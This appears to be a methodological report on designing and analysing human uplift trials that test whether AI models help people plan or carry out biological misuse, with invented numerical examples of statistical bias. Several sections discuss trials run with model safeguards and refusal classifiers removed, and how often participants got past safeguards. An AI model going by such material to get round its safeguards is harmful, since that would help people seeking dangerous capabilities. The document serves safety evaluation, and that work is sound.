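People who don't know how to use a model may get little from it. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show hardly any uplift at first, then succeed at the same task after six months of learning about AI tools. Another distinguished how well people can use AI for a task now from how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. Untrained participants are suited to measuring current ability, and training them brings a trial closer to measuring what people will be able to do later.

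OpenAI trained all its participants to use language models, including the control group, who then had no access to one. The course covered ways of getting better answers and common failures such as invented facts. Because both groups took it, any general benefit from the course, such as more careful reading, could not be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Mouton and colleagues likewise gave every team a short introduction to AI assistants. Anthropic gave its participants no guidance on using their tools, so if they used Claude badly, that would have lowered the measured benefit.

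Researchers can also recruit only people with AI experience, or balance that experience across the two groups. Neither step biases the comparison, because both happen before assignment, but selective recruitment changes whose uplift the study measures. The participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues were novices in biology, and some had worked in prompt engineering or evaluating language models. That combination may be uncommon among the people a threat model describes, though it is probably becoming more common each year.

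### Materials and ready-made plans

In Anthropic's trial, "acquisition" meant writing a plan, and participants obtained nothing. Anthropic says that such text-based trials leave out access to materials, tacit knowledge (skill that is hard to put into words) and the persistence of the person attempting the harm.

In the causal graph, a trial like this measures only T → M, where M is the quality of the plan. Supplying materials would have let participants go on to the next step. Without that step, the trial can't show whether a better plan leads to more success. A model might improve every part of a plan that a grader can check but none of the parts that decide whether the work succeeds, and the trial would still find a large effect.

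Giving both groups a laboratory lets a study test hands-on work, but the tasks must be hard enough to leave room for improvement. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. It took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people suppose. That may be so, but the protocols were also easy, and a study can't measure much benefit from AI on a task that nearly everyone can do without it.

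Researchers may also give participants a plan, or a document from which they could make one, and this can remove most of AI's measured effect. Zhang and colleagues tested people on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The longer tasks were done by 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience, who typically did one each and worked either only with AI or only without it. AI helped on seven of the eight sets. For example, the average score on a test of practical virology problems was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, and on a test about human pathogens the scores were 0.413 and 0.104.

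The exception was a long virology design task, on which people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, a statistically negligible difference. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this task. They suggest that this replaced a literature search with reading one paper, and so removed the part of the work where AI would have helped most. Their explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because the models did not have the paper, some of them refused requests, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. A cleaner test would give the paper to a random half of each group.

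OpenAI fixed the earlier steps less obviously, by having each of its five tasks concern a different biological agent and process. This was a sensible precaution against anyone combining the answers into a usable whole. But it also meant that the quality of an answer at one stage could not affect later stages, so the trial could not detect help that accumulates across them.

### Teammates and expert advice

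A model may help by standing in for a knowledgeable colleague. If both groups already have such a colleague, the model can add little in this way. If only the control group has one, the trial compares AI with human advice. Paskov and colleagues report that some studies do this on purpose.

Mouton and colleagues relied on the teams themselves for much of the expertise. Their main comparison had 12 teams of three, and the suggested team included a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who had worked with language models. The researchers wrote four scenarios that set the attackers' aims, location, target population and resources. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan, and they did not carry out any of it.

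Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The overall score, which the researchers call viability, was the geometric mean of the two:

viability = √(biological × operational)

This penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. One AI team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37 rather than the ordinary average of 2.88. The AI teams averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

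A single score can also hide opposite effects. Teams with one of the two models scored 0.50 points lower than internet-only teams on biology, but at least as high on operations in all four scenarios. Their viability score was 0.12 points higher. With only four teams per condition, these differences are not good evidence of a real effect in either direction. But a larger study with the same scoring could report "no uplift" when the AI had helped with one step and hindered another.

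The makeup of a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had AI. Three extra teams worked on the same scenario, each with a language model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations, and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, fewer experts graded its plan, and they skipped the discussion held for the other plans, whose scores fell by more than half a point on average afterward. After reviewing the chat logs and talking with the team, the researchers attributed its biology score to careful reading of published papers rather than to the model.

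The two inexperienced teams are the closest to the people whom AI is supposed to help most, but the study can't estimate their uplift because no similar team worked with only the internet. If researchers add a new kind of participant only to the AI arm, they can measure how those participants did with AI but not how much of that was due to AI.

### Time limits

The time limit can determine whether a study finds that AI raises the success rate. Suppose everyone needs 10 hours for a task without AI and 6 hours with it. With a limit of 8 hours, everyone with AI succeeds and everyone without it fails. With a limit of 12 hours, everyone in both groups succeeds, and with a limit of 5 hours, nobody does. AI reduces the time needed by 4 hours in all three cases, but the success rates differ only under the 8-hour limit.

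The right time limit therefore depends on whether the people in the threat model would run out of time. Some might, if they feared discovery, while others could go on for months. In either case, recording how long each person takes helps the analysis separate faster work from better work. OpenAI's limit was 5 hours, but participants took about 3 hours on average and all but two of the 100 finished. The limit probably kept few of them from completing the tasks, though it did rule out weeks of reading and revision.

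More time can help the AI group more than the control group. When Zhang and colleagues collected provisional answers at intervals, scores rose over time on most tasks for people with AI and stayed almost flat for people without it. An early deadline would have made the AI's advantage look smaller. It could make the advantage look larger on tasks where patient searching eventually leads to the answer.

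### Safeguards on or off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters. A trial with these safeguards on measures the uplift from the product as people would use it, including the time they lose to refusals. Turning the safeguards off lets researchers measure what the model could contribute if they failed or somebody removed them.

Mouton and colleagues left the models' safeguards on. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searching, which would explain why their scores resembled those of the internet-only teams. The researchers conclude that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack, but the study's design does not support a conclusion that strong, because the same result could have come from a model that lacked useful information or from one that had plenty but refused to give it.

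Anthropic presents its 2025 trials as an update to that study, noting that the two designs were similar and that models had improved greatly since. But Anthropic's participants also used a model without safeguards, had two days instead of seven weeks, and were assessed by different graders. Comparing the two results therefore can't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from the absence of refusals.

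OpenAI's trial has the same difficulty within a single study. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The larger gain among experts might be due to their expertise, the more compliant model or chance. Walsh (2024) writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that study design influenced the findings of both OpenAI and RAND, and that neither set is conclusive.

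Safeguards can also be on and make little difference. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. "Safeguards on" is therefore too vague a description, because it leaves out which safeguards were on, how often they blocked something, and whether they changed during the trial. One expert planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing far more requests while the team was still designing the experiment.

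A third arm can separate what the model could add from what its safeguards hold back. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of people succeed with the internet, 14% with a safeguarded model and 25% with the same model unsafeguarded. The model could add 15 points, and the safeguards hold back 11 of them. A trial with two arms would have shown only the 4-point gain with safeguards or the 15-point gain without them. If a third arm is too expensive, the unsafeguarded comparison is the more cautious choice for a developer, since safeguards can fail after release. The report has to identify which version the participants used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of models, requires this, along with a description of the people who provided the human comparison and how the researchers obtained their results.

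### What one route cannot rule out

Together these choices restrict participants to one or a few routes from the AI to the outcome. Some restriction is unavoidable, but according to Paskov and colleagues it is defensible only if researchers specify it clearly, communicate it openly and match it to their research question. Their interviewees warned that a null result on one route doesn't rule out an effect by another. This is especially important for misuse, because people who might misuse AI can choose their route, which trial participants usually can't do.

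For example, suppose two routes lead to the same result. Without AI, 5% of people succeed by the first route and 1% by the second. With AI, 5% still succeed by the first, but 15% succeed by the second. A trial that confines everyone to the first route would show no uplift, because 5% of each group would succeed. But if people can choose and know which route gives them the better chance, those without AI take the first, those with AI take the second, and the success rate rises from 5% to 15%. The researchers may well have picked the first route because it is the easiest one today. That is a good reason to include it, but it doesn't justify leaving out other routes, since AI can change which one is easiest.

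In the study by Mouton and colleagues, one team with AI access planned to outsource a difficult part of the biological work and spent its effort on operations instead. It scored 4.75 for operational feasibility, compared with 3.25 for the internet-only team in the same scenario, and did almost as well on biology. We can't tell from one team whether the AI caused this switch, but a trial that prescribed the method would have prevented it.

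Adding more routes doesn't make a practice environment realistic. The expert on the cybersecurity study worried that the team's environments might not resemble real networks, in which case the uplift measured there would matter little.

There is little public evidence about any of these routes. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a survey of seven AI companies, lists one trial, by Anthropic. OpenAI's entry is "None", although OpenAI published its GPT-4 trial in 2024, so the survey presumably covered only newer models.

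The table shows which steps the main biological trials covered, including the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The researchers set the goal in all of these trials, and none of the trials covered use.

| Trial | Finding information | Planning | Obtaining materials | Hands-on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Measured | Measured in five unconnected tasks | Absent (described in writing) | Absent (described in writing) |
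| Mouton and colleagues | Measured only through the plan | Measured | Absent (described in writing) | Absent (described in writing) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Measured only through the plan | Measured | Absent (described in writing) | Absent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Measured, but key paper supplied for one task set | Measured in some tasks | Absent | Absent |
| Hong and colleagues | Measured only through laboratory results | Measured only through laboratory results | Supplied | Measured |

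## What the analysis should not filter on or adjust for

A trial can let a step vary and still lose AI's effect on that step in the analysis. Researchers may want to exclude participants who made little progress, or adjust for how well each person did at an earlier step. Both are forms of conditioning, and both can bias the estimated effect of AI access when they use a post-treatment variable, meaning anything that happens after assignment and that AI access could affect.

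Comparing only the people who passed an intermediate step introduces two separate errors. First, the estimate leaves out any help the AI gave in getting people past that step, which may be the main way it helps. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) calls this overadjustment bias. Its definition also covers adjusting for a proxy that follows from the step, such as the hours a participant spent on the work after it. Second, the comparison conditions on a collider, as in the earlier planning example. This creates selection bias because people who passed the step with the AI will tend to differ in skill from people who passed it without.

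### The skill example

Half the participants in a hypothetical trial are skilled. Without AI, 80% of the skilled people and 20% of the unskilled people reach a certain step. With AI, 80% and 60% reach it. After the step, 50% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled succeed, with or without AI, and nobody succeeds without reaching it. With 1,000 people in each arm, the results are:

| | Without AI | With AI |
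|---|---|---|
| Skilled people who reach the step | 400 | 400 |
| Unskilled people who reach the step | 100 | 300 |
| Skilled people who succeed | 200 | 200 |
| Unskilled people who succeed | 10 | 30 |
| Success rate among all 1,000 | 21% | 23% |
| Success rate among those who reached the step | 42% | 33% |

AI raises the overall success rate by 2 percentage points. But among people who reached the step, the success rate is 9 points lower with AI, so an analyst who looked only at them would conclude that AI makes people worse at the later work.

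Yet AI did not reduce anyone's chance of success. Suppose everyone who would reach the step without AI also reaches it with AI. Those 500 people have the same chance of success in both arms. AI also brings 200 unskilled people to the step who would otherwise have stopped earlier, and 20 of them succeed. They lower the average success rate because they are less skilled than the original 500.

We can measure the two errors separately in this example. If researchers placed everyone at the step, 30% of each arm would succeed, so the controlled direct effect is zero. Excluding the effect that runs through the step therefore changes the result from 2 points to 0, and collider bias then changes it from 0 to −9.

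Controlling for the step in a statistical model has the same problem. The model in effect compares the arms separately among people who reached the step (−9 points) and people who did not (0 points). It then averages the two differences, weighted by group size, which gives about −5.5 points.

Adjusting for skill as well would remove the collider error, since in both arms, 50% of skilled participants and 10% of unskilled participants who reach the step go on to succeed. The estimate would then be zero, which is the correct controlled direct effect but not the total effect. This works only because skill is the one thing besides AI that affects both reaching the step and succeeding afterwards. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022), crediting the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, state that conditioning on an intermediate variable has no valid causal interpretation unless that variable is as good as random,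 given the treatment and the measured covariates. In a real trial, patience and prior knowledge would probably matter too, and researchers can seldom be sure that they have measured every such factor.

### How often researchers make the mistake

These errors are common among professional researchers. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, checked all 75 articles on experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them (46.7%), the researchers conditioned on a variable that the treatment could plausibly have affected. Sixteen articles adjusted for such a variable, 11 dropped or selected cases by it, and eight did both. In nine articles, the researchers' own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

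Montgomery and colleagues then ran their own experiment to show how large the distortion can be. They recruited 1,234 people online and showed them a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. The sentence about Trump lowered the average rating by 0.21 points. This estimate is unbiased because it compares all participants by the group they were assigned to.

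To imitate an analyst who suspects that the sentence worked by changing how conservative the judge seemed, Montgomery and colleagues calculated how far each participant's own ideology was from the ideology the participant attributed to the judge. Adjusting for this distance shrank the effect to −0.06, which was no longer statistically significant. Among people who placed themselves close to the judge, the effect was +0.26, and among everyone else it was −0.46, twice the true estimate. Both were highly significant. The sign and size of the estimated effect therefore depended on how the analysis used this distance.

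The cause was the same as in the skill example. Participants rated the judge's ideology after reading her biography, and the sentence about Trump made her seem more conservative. Among participants who felt close to her, those who had read that sentence were therefore more conservative than those who had not, so the analyst would have been comparing conservatives with centrists.

Filters that look like basic quality control can do this too. Montgomery and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber in which an authority could punish people for not paying into a common pot. The original analysis left out cases where the authority punished someone who had paid although others had not, presumably because these looked like misunderstandings. But the experiment varied how the authority was paid and how much the other players could see, and either might change how often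 such cases occurred. In the full data, one of the effects of limiting what players could see was −0.58 and not statistically significant. After dropping those cases and adjusting for earlier behaviour, it was −0.72 and significant. Uplift researchers would take the same risk by excluding participants who "misunderstood the task", since chatbots are good at explaining tasks.

Montgomery and colleagues argue that testing whether the variable differs between the arms, a common defence, can't justify filtering on it or adjusting for it. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and an average difference of zero can hide effects on individuals. For example, an AI might get 10% of people past a step and mislead another 10% who would have passed it alone. The pass rates would be identical, but different kinds of people would have passed in each arm.

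They advise against adjusting for post-treatment variables or using them to select data. They acknowledge that researchers do this to address real problems, such as dropout and rule-breaking, and recommend other ways of dealing with each.

### Outcomes that only some people have

Filtering can seem unavoidable when the outcome exists only for some participants, such as when graders score a written plan and some participants never wrote one. Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (2026) describes a trial that measures patients' quality of life after a year, which is undefined for patients who have died.

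*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) works through a case from political science. White, Nathan and Faller emailed election officials a question about voting rules, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers also wanted to know whether the replies to Latino names were less friendly. Comparing the replies that arrived gives a difference of −3.5 percentage points, but those replies come from two different sets of officials. Some officials would answer either name and some only one, and for an official who ignores one of the names, the effect on friendliness is undefined.

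Coppock tries three remedies:

- Calculating the most extreme effects that the data allow among officials who would answer either name. These run from −66 to +65 points, which is almost no information.
- Using the experiment's matched pairs of officials, and keeping the 719 pairs in which both replied. This gives about −5.5 points, if one assumes that both would still have replied had the names been swapped.
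- Redefining the outcome so that a reply that never came counts as not friendly. The effect is then −6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.5 to −2.7.

For an uplift trial, it is usually best to redefine the outcome as "wrote a plan that met the standard" and count participants who wrote nothing as not meeting it. Everyone then has an outcome, and the comparison keeps the benefit of random assignment. The result does not separate the AI's effect on whether people finish from its effect on the quality of what they produce, but the combined effect is generally what matters for a decision about release. If plans receive a graded score, the score assigned to a missing plan can affect the result, so researchers should choose it before seeing the data.

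Comparing completion times only among people who finished can also mislead. Suppose ten people would finish a task without AI, in 20 hours on average. With AI, those ten would take 16 hours, and ten more who would otherwise have failed would finish in 30 hours. The average time among finishers would rise from 20 hours to 23, although AI made ten people faster and enabled ten others to finish. Reporting the share of all participants who had finished by 10, 20 and 30 hours avoids this problem.

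### What to measure before assignment

Adjusting for variables measured before assignment, such as skill, education and experience with chatbots, is safe because AI access can't have changed them. A randomised trial doesn't need this adjustment to remove bias, but adjusting can make the estimate more precise by accounting for differences in success that have nothing to do with the AI. Montgomery and colleagues also recommend checking participants' attention before assignment, so that researchers can exclude inattentive participants without unbalancing the arms.

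Researchers can safely record a participant's age at the end of the study because the AI could not have affected the answer. But it may affect other answers that seem fixed. For example, someone who has spent eight weeks with a chatbot may describe her earlier experience with chatbots differently from someone who has spent eight weeks without one.

Measuring things early also has a drawback, because the questions may change how people behave. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using a survey experiment in Kenya. The experiment tested whether a campaign speech about land was more persuasive to people who felt insecure about their own land. Asking about land before the speech might put the subject in everyone's mind and weaken the speech's effect, while asking afterwards might let the speech change the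 answers.

Blackwell and colleagues prove that neither order, by itself, reveals whether the effect differs between the two kinds of people. They then calculate how much of each problem would put the direction of the finding in doubt. Leaving sampling error aside, when interviewers asked afterwards, the direction became uncertain once more than 7% of people's answers might have changed. When they asked beforehand, it became uncertain once about 20% of people might have reacted differently to the speech, assuming all such reactions went the same way. The finding was therefore more fragile when interviewers asked afterwards, although the before-only results were too imprecise to settle the matter.

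Blackwell and colleagues cite two recent studies that found little sign that asking questions before the treatment distorts results, but they caution against assuming this holds everywhere. They suggest using existing records, asking the questions in a separate survey well in advance, or randomising whether the questions come before or after the treatment.

A biology test on the first morning of an uplift trial might teach participants something, and a question about chatbots might remind the control group that chatbots exist. The comparison between the arms is still fair if both answer the same questions, but it measures uplift among people who have taken a test, which is another condition of the kind discussed in the previous section. That seems a much smaller problem than adjusting for skill measured too late, and asking the questions in a screening survey a few weeks before the trial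 would reduce it further.

Timing also determines whether it is safe to control for participants' AI skill in the analysis, a suggestion Paskov and colleagues collected from practitioners. It is safe if researchers tested that skill before assignment, even if they decide on the adjustment later, though deciding after seeing the results can introduce another kind of bias. Testing skill at the end makes the adjustment unsafe, because people in the AI arm have been practising by then. Adjusting for the final score would remove any benefit that came from learning to use the AI well. It would also compare people who became good with the AI during the trial with control participants who were already good.

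Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, says that when assignment wasn't random, adjusting for a post-treatment variable may be advisable in two situations. One is when the variable can stand in for something important that nobody measured beforehand, as test scores from the second year of high school might stand in for scores from before high school. The other is when the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment was not expected to affect much. In both, he recommends checking how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable. This advice could help a researcher comparing people who chose to use an AI with people who didn't, but it isn't a reason to adjust in a randomised trial, where assignment has already balanced skill on average.

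### Rule-breakers and people who ignore the AI

Some participants in the control arm use a chatbot anyway, which researchers call contamination, and some in the AI arm hardly use the AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is likely to be a bigger problem in these studies than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug.

An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares everyone by the arm they were assigned to, whatever they then did. A *per-protocol* analysis includes only people who followed the rules, so it compares people in the AI arm who used the AI with people in the control arm who did not. It therefore filters on behaviour that comes after assignment, even though it may look like the better measure of what AI does.

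An invented trial has 1,000 people in each arm. In each arm, 10% of people would use AI whatever the rules ("always-users") and 10% would not use it even if they had it ("never-users"). The other 80% are *compliers*, who use AI if the trial gives it to them and otherwise don't. Of the compliers, 20% succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, so AI raises their success rate by 10 percentage points.

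The table shows two versions of this trial. In the first, the always-users are keen and able, and 60% of them succeed, compared with 5% of never-users. In the second, the always-users turn to AI because they are struggling, and 5% of them succeed, compared with 40% of never-users, who are confident experts.

| Analysis | Keen people break the rules | Struggling people break the rules |
|---|---|---|
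| Intention-to-treat | 30.5% − 22.5% = 8 points | 28.5% − 20.5% = 8 points |
| Control rule-breakers removed | 30.5% − 18.3% = 12.2 points | 28.5% − 22.2% = 6.3 points |
| Per-protocol | 33.3% − 18.3% = 15 points | 27.2% − 22.2% = 5 points |

The per-protocol result is 15 points in one version and 5 in the other, although AI has the same effect in both. Removing only the control participants who cheated doesn't solve the problem, because it removes always-users from the control arm but not from the AI arm. Nobody can identify them in the AI arm, since everyone there is supposed to use AI.

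Practitioners also suggested removing violators. Some proposed monitoring the control group and excluding anyone who uses AI. Others proposed an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to cheating without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. Either approach could bias the results, because cheating is probably related to how well participants would have done without AI.

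Researchers can safely exclude rule-breakers before assignment. They could have everyone work without AI on a monitored practice task, send home anyone who cheats, and randomise the rest. But this selects people who follow rules, and a misuse study is meant to represent people who don't. Researchers can also safely drop data for a reason that neither the arm nor the participant could influence, such as a power cut that closed the whole laboratory for a day.

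An amnesty is still valuable, for a different purpose. If participants answer honestly, it shows how many control participants used AI, and with that number researchers can estimate the effect on compliers without excluding anyone:

effect among compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

In both versions of the example, this is 8 points ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 10 points, which is correct. The formula works because always-users and never-users behave the same way in both arms, so the whole 8-point difference between the arms must come from the 80% who are compliers.

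The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Assignment was random.
- Assignment affects success only through use of the AI. This fails if people lose heart when they learn that they are in the control arm, or if the AI arm also gets extra training.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they are told, using AI only when it is forbidden.
- "Using AI" means the same thing in both arms. If the AI arm has a model without safeguards and the cheats use an ordinary public chatbot, then the cheats received a weaker treatment, and the formula doesn't give the effect of either model.

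The definition of "use" can also bias the estimate. If researchers count only people who wrote at least ten prompts as users, someone who got a decisive answer from her third prompt counts as a non-user, even though AI access changed her result. Her gain would then inflate the estimated effect for compliers. Counting anyone who wrote a prompt as a user is safer.

Dividing by 0.80 also widens the confidence interval. If the interval for the intention-to-treat effect runs from 2 to 14 points, the interval for compliers runs from about 2.5 to 17.5. An effect that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero in the intention-to-treat analysis generally won't be in the complier analysis either.

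Reporting both figures is especially important in misuse studies, because participants who ignore their assignment dilute the intention-to-treat effect and make the AI look safer. In a drug trial, the same dilution usually errs on the side of caution, because it makes the drug look weaker. If 40% of the control arm in the example had used AI instead of 10%, with the same effect on compliers, the intention-to-treat effect would have been only 5 points. The intention-to-treat result should still come first, since it needs the fewest assumptions, but reporting it without the contamination rate can be falsely reassuring.

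Preventing contamination is better than correcting for it. The practitioners also suggest restricting laptops, blocking websites, and scheduling the arms at different times. Paskov and colleagues note that paying participants for success makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but also gives the control group more reason to cheat.

### People who leave

Intention-to-treat analysis needs an outcome for every participant, but people who leave a trial may not have one. Analysing only those who stayed filters on a post-treatment variable if AI access affects who leaves. It probably does, because people without AI may get stuck and give up more often.

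Suppose 200 people start in each arm. In the AI arm, 180 stay and 54 of them succeed. In the control arm, 150 stay and 45 succeed. Among those who stayed, the success rate is 30% in both arms, so AI seems to have no effect. Counting everyone who left as a failure gives 27% in the AI arm and 22.5% in the control arm, a difference of 4.5 points.

Which figure is better depends on why participants left. Those who gave up because the task was too hard should count as failures, since an attacker who gives up also fails, but those who left because of illness might have gone on to succeed. Researchers should therefore ask participants why they left, in the same way in both arms, and record the answers.

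When it is unclear why participants dropped out, researchers can calculate bounds on the effect by assuming the most extreme outcomes for them. The lower bound assumes that everyone who left the AI arm would have failed and everyone who left the control arm would have succeeded, which gives 27% − 47.5% = −20.5 points. The opposite assumption gives 37% − 22.5% = +14.5 points. The range is 35 points wide, the sum of the two dropout rates (10% and 25%). It shows how much any narrower answer depends on assumptions about the missing people.

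The surest way to narrow the range is to find out what happened to some of the people with missing outcomes. Montgomery and colleagues recommend following up a sample of them and combining the results with bounds for those who remain missing. In a written exercise, for example, researchers could offer a random selection of dropouts extra payment to finish. Paskov and colleagues mention another method, giving more weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. This removes the bias only if the measured characteristics account for everything relevant about who leaves.

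### Comparing people who would have done the same

Researchers can ask about people who reach a step without filtering on who was seen to reach it. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, propose grouping people by what they would do under each assignment. For a step that people either reach or don't, there are four groups, or *principal strata*: people who would reach it either way, only with AI, only without AI, or not at all. Assignment doesn't change anyone's stratum, so a stratum works like a characteristic that people had before the trial, and comparing the arms within it gives a causal effect. When the step is using the AI, compliers are one of these strata.

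In the skill example, 500 of every 1,000 people would reach the step with or without AI, and AI has no effect on their success. Another 200 would reach it only with AI, which raises their success rate from zero to 10%. The remaining 300 would never reach it. AI therefore raises the overall success rate by 20% × 10 points = 2 points, and it doesn't lower the success rate in any of the three groups.

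Researchers can't observe which stratum most people belong to, so they often assume that the treatment never stops anyone from reaching the step. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* (2026) shows what can be inferred from this assumption when the step is survival. In the skill example, the assumption implies that anyone who reaches the step in the control arm would also have reached it with the AI, and anyone who fails to reach it in the AI arm would also have failed without the AI. But the 700 people who reach it in the AI arm are still a mixture of 500 who would have reached it anyway and 200 who reached it because of the AI.

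An analyst who didn't know anyone's skill could still calculate bounds on AI's effect on the people who would reach the step either way. The AI arm has 230 successes among those 700 people. If all 200 of the people whom the AI helped reach the step succeeded, only 30 of the other 500 did, or 6%. If none of the 200 succeeded, 230 of the 500 did, or 46%. The rate in the control arm is 42%, so the effect lies between −36 and +4 percentage points.

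If the researchers had tested skill before assignment, they could do this calculation separately for skilled and unskilled people. The same 400 skilled people reach the step in both arms, so there is no mixture among them and the effect on them is exactly zero. Combining them with the unskilled people gives a range from −2 to +4 points, so a short test before the trial would narrow the range from 40 points wide to 6.

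*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that the method concerns an unknown, possibly very small subset of people and relies on assumptions that no experiment could disprove. The assumption that AI never holds anyone back is open to doubt, since a model can give confident bad advice. At a debate among statisticians in the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen added that nobody knows who belongs to the stratum in the next population either. He was less worried about compliers in trials where the control arm can't get the treatment, because the effect on them can then be estimated under reasonable assumptions, including that participants don't know which arm they are in. Uplift trials can rarely meet that condition, because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. In the same debate,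 Devan Mehrotra defended principal stratification, which his team had used for the main analysis of a major HIV vaccine trial.

The stratum of people who would reach a step with or without AI help is worth studying when the concern is capable actors who need help only with later work. It is the wrong group to use when deciding whether to release a model. In the skill example, all of the extra successes come from people outside this stratum.

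### Refusals and numbers of prompts

If analysts drop the participants whom the model refused, to see what the AI can do when it complies, they can bias the comparison between arms. Participants who get far enough to ask specific, sensitive questions are more likely to be refused than those who only ask general ones, so the filter may remove the most capable people from the AI arm while the control arm loses nobody. A third arm with an unsafeguarded model, as described in the previous section, avoids the need for this filter.

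If the model starts refusing more halfway through a study, researchers can split the results by the date each participant joined. This won't bias the comparison as long as they recruited and assigned people to both arms throughout, because people join before they are assigned. They should compare the AI and control arms separately for people who joined before the change and people who joined after it. Anyone who was partway through at the time belongs in a third group, because those in the AI arm used both versions of the model.

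People choose how many prompts to write, so treating that number like the dose of a drug can introduce a large bias. Suppose 100 people in the AI arm find a task fairly easy and write about 10 prompts each, while another 100 find it hard and write about 40. AI raises the success rate from 40% to 50% in the first group and from 5% to 20% in the second. The heavy users gain more from the AI but still succeed 30 points less often than the light users, so an analyst who plotted success against prompts would conclude that heavy use does harm.

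The bias can also go the other way. Someone who gives up in the first week of an eight-week trial writes no more prompts, so persistent people accumulate more prompts and more successes even if the AI contributes nothing. The two biases can cancel, which is another reason not to read much into the flat relationship in the laboratory trial.

A fair comparison would match the heavy users with control participants who would have written as many prompts if given the AI, but nobody knows who those people are. Rubin gives two examples of how intermediate outcomes can mislead, one of which is dose and response among people who don't follow their assignment. He says the subject has confused even great statisticians such as R. A. Fisher.

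Chat logs are still worth keeping. Several experts in the interviews valued them for auditing what participants did, and researchers can also use them to detect contamination, see where people got stuck and get ideas for what to test next. But to learn the effect of using an AI more, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by giving some people a daily limit.

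## A laboratory trial read step by step

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the best available example of how these choices affect a real result. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked on biology tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 77 of them with AI and 76 without. The researchers found no benefit from AI on their main outcome and small signs of benefit on almost every other measure. They also published a lot of data on the intermediate steps, and that data is easy to misinterpret.

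### How the trial worked

Most participants were science or engineering students, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions and worked without technical instruction from staff. Before being assigned to an arm, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. Both arms could search the web, and the AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the control arm's devices. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which arm each result came from.

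Participants could read online forums but not post on them or message anyone, so AI was the only outside source that could respond to their questions. A real novice could also ask a person, so the trial may overstate AI's advantage over ordinary internet use. The available models also changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The result therefore reflects access to whatever three developers offered that summer rather than the effect of any one model.

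The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks because together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and chose tasks whose products did not combine into anything dangerous.

Participants had some choice about which task to work on, but not every task was open from the start. Everyone first had to reach a set standard in micropipetting. So few did initially that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day, and they let anyone who still hadn't met it by day 10 move on anyway. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Cloning was available early in the trial, but RNA quantification only from session 23.

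### Which effect the trial estimates

For the whole path from intention to harm, the trial estimates a controlled direct effect, because the researchers chose the goal and gave everyone a laboratory and an inventory of materials. If L = 1 means that a person has a stocked laboratory, this effect is

E[Y(1, L = 1) − Y(0, L = 1)].

For the steps inside the laboratory, from finding information to doing the work, the result is a total effect.

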